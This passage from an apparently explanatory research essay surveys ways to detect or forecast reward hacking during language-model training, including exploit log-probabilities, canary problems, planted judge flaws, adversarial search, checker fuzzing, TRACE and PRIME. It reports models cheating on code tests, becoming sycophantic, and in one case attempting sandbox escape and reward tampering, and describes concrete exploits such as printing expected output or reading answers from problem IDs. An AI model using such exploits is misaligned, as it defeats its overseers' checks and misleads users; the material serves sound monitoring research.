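EleutherAI's first fine-tuning experiment tested part of this idea by measuring kinds of exploit that the models had not trained on. GPT-OSS-20b often used the new kinds even without a request to hack, so a rise in the known exploits would have been a useful sign of the new ones. Qwen 3 32B mainly carried over the ability to find exploits when asked, and rarely used the new kinds otherwise. Its scores on ordinary prompts could have risen steeply for the exploits in its training data while it still rarely used others.

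Whether a known exploit works as a gauge depends on the model, so a developer would have to test it for each one. The evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, and all the exploits were in coding problems with hints, which probably made it easier for the habit to carry over from one exploit to another. Fine-tuning generally made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. There were a few exceptions. For example, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20b found the exploit of replacing part of the program with a mock version only after fine-tuning.

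The Hacker experiments provide some evidence from reinforcement learning that one kind of exploit can indicate a broader change, even between very different tasks. When Beigi, Jin and colleagues trained the Hacker only to cheat on code, its rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it only on sycophancy raised cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

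In these experiments, a model trained to exploit one thing exploited others more often. This doesn't show that a flat curve is reassuring. For that, the known exploits would have to become more likely whenever any other exploit does. The ten-curve example shows how their log-probability could instead stay flat or fall.

As a more direct measure, EleutherAI has proposed including some easily hackable problems in the evaluation set as "canaries". A developer could fix a flaw in the training environment but leave it in a few test problems. If the policy starts to exploit the flaw there, its tendency to cheat has probably increased. Measuring the log-probability of the exploit's text on the canary problems might detect the change sooner, but EleutherAI has not published a test of either method.

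### Ways to lengthen the list

The most realistic additions come from past training runs. For one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own environments that models had hacked in real runs or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, this model tried to escape its sandbox and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. A collection like this supplies exploits that models can find, in wording that a related model might use.

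However, past runs supply only the exploits that someone noticed. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training. Newer models may also find exploits that older ones could not. In a later post about security incidents involving its models, Anthropic said reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

Planting a flaw guarantees that the researchers know at least one exploit. Wang and colleagues did this with the biased judges described earlier, in an environment called CHERRL. They tried four features (particular words, a blessing, self-praise and a fixed format) on two sets of tasks, for a total of eight runs. Hacking began in six runs, between steps 68 and 478, and never began in the other two. Having both outcomes is useful for testing a warning signal because researchers can measure both lead times and false alarms.

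Tracking planted flaws is less informative about natural ones. In the six runs that hacked, the policy tended to find a feature sooner the more often it already appeared in good answers relative to bad ones. Wang and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps. The ratio was 0.53 for the slowest run and 1.02 for the fastest, and its rank correlation with the onset step was −0.83. A planted feature that rarely appears in good answers might therefore go unused while the policy exploits a natural flaw that fits the task better. Two flat curves for planted features would not have ruled out other weaknesses in the judge.

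Adversarial search trains a model to find natural flaws. The reward for the Hacker described above combines the reward model's score with a term that favors outputs accepted as genuine by a detector, the Auditor. As the Auditor learns to recognize the Hacker's tricks, the Hacker has to find others, and the researchers keep examples that are difficult for the Auditor. This process can produce exploits that no person would have written down.

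The search's results depend on how the researchers set it up. A penalty keeps the Hacker close to the original model, so it may never reach very unusual exploits that a long training run could. The Hacker also searches a fixed reward model, and later changes to that model could open new flaws. An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit doesn't reliably recognize others, so a search in one domain is a poor substitute for a search in another. Beigi, Jin and colleagues report AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77 when they transferred the Auditor between sycophancy and overlong answers, but only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfers to or from code.

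Fuzzing, a standard way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs, can find candidate exploits without a trained model. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong answers from templates and gave each one to a flawed checker and a stricter version of it. An answer that only the flawed checker accepts, such as a program that prints the expected result instead of returning it, is a candidate exploit. The flawed checkers accepted 83% of the wrong answers in math, 87% in formatted requests to software tools and 56% in code.

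Those high rates are unsurprising, because Ray deliberately put the bugs in the checkers. The test of math-verify, an existing open-source math checker, is more informative. It accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray's rules counted as wrong. All ten contained the right value somewhere in the text without marking it as the final answer, so the disagreement is partly about format.

Templates cover only the kinds of bug their author thought of, and comparing two checkers can't reveal a flaw that both share. Ray also points out that the templates don't represent what a trained model would write. Log-probabilities could help with this last problem. Fuzzing finds wrong answers that the checker rewards, and log-probabilities show which of them the policy is likely to produce. Together they give rough versions of the two quantities that Lyu and colleagues multiplied to predict which exploit would win.

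### Signals that depend less on a named exploit

Other methods look for signs of exploitation in general. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, which assumes that cheating takes less reasoning than solving the task. TRACE cuts off the model's reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer immediately and measures the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used.

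Suppose a math problem's ID number happens to be the right answer. A model that solves the problem might need 80% of its reasoning before it can answer correctly, which gives an area of about 0.2. A model that copies the ID could answer correctly after 10%, which gives an area of about 0.9, even if the rest of its reasoning looks like a genuine solution. An evaluator could see this difference without knowing about the ID numbers.

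TRACE detected this kind of cheating well in experiments with a small Qwen model. On math problems, its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with missed cases and false alarms, was close to 1.0. A larger model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On code, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1.

But the TRACE score rose only once the model had started to hack. Until then, the model needs its usual amount of reasoning, so the score stays normal. TRACE therefore detects hacking in progress but does not forecast it. It can also miss exploits that take as much reasoning as the task itself, and it does not work for models that answer without reasoning. Its threshold is the original model's average score, so TRACE is less sensitive if that model already cheats. If training makes the model keep reasoning after it has found the answer, honest work will also score higher.

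TRACE can still help build a list of known exploits. In one experiment, Wang, Joshi and colleagues put the answer in the problem ID in about a quarter of the training data. Once the model began to hack, its outputs separated into two groups, one with high TRACE scores and one with low scores. The researchers asked a language model to compare the groups, and it identified the ID as the loophole. A developer could then add that exploit to the list and track its log-probability in later runs.

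The CHERRL study tested another way to find unnamed exploits. An AI agent read the training logs without being told which feature earned the bonus, and compared early answers with late ones to narrow down when they had changed. In the six runs that hacked, the agent's best version placed the onset within 16 steps of the reference point in five cases and 82 steps late in the sixth. Two monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six runs. The agent did better because it compared answers across training, so it too found exploits after they had become common.

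The warning from PRIME, the score used by Beigi and colleagues, came about 40 steps before sustained hacking. The score combines measures of three abilities, which appeared at different times. The model became able to judge whether a program was correct at about step 27, to predict the checker's verdict at about step 47, and to explain how a program exploited the checker at about step 103, some 60 steps before sustained hacking. The earliest ability is the least specific sign of hacking, since a model learning to program honestly should also get better at judging programs.

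PRIME doesn't need the exact wording the policy will use, but the programs in its questions exploit three known flaws. There is some evidence that the underlying signal extends further. Beigi and colleagues also looked for the three abilities in the model's internal activations. On a held-out family of exploits, the AUCs were 0.81 to 0.86, only slightly below the usual 0.85 to 0.90. But those exploits came from the same coding environment and worked against the same kind of checker. An exploit of a biased judge could differ from them much more.

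Zhang's study included a check that needs neither a named exploit nor a training run. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each task from the original model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. That count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, because the original model already made the mistakes that were later rewarded. These mistakes did not become more frequent during training, so there was no onset to predict.

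Checking 16 solutions to a task would probably miss a rare exploit. If none of them exploits the tests, the true exploit rate on that task could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. Log-probabilities can measure much smaller chances, but only for an exploit that someone has already written down.
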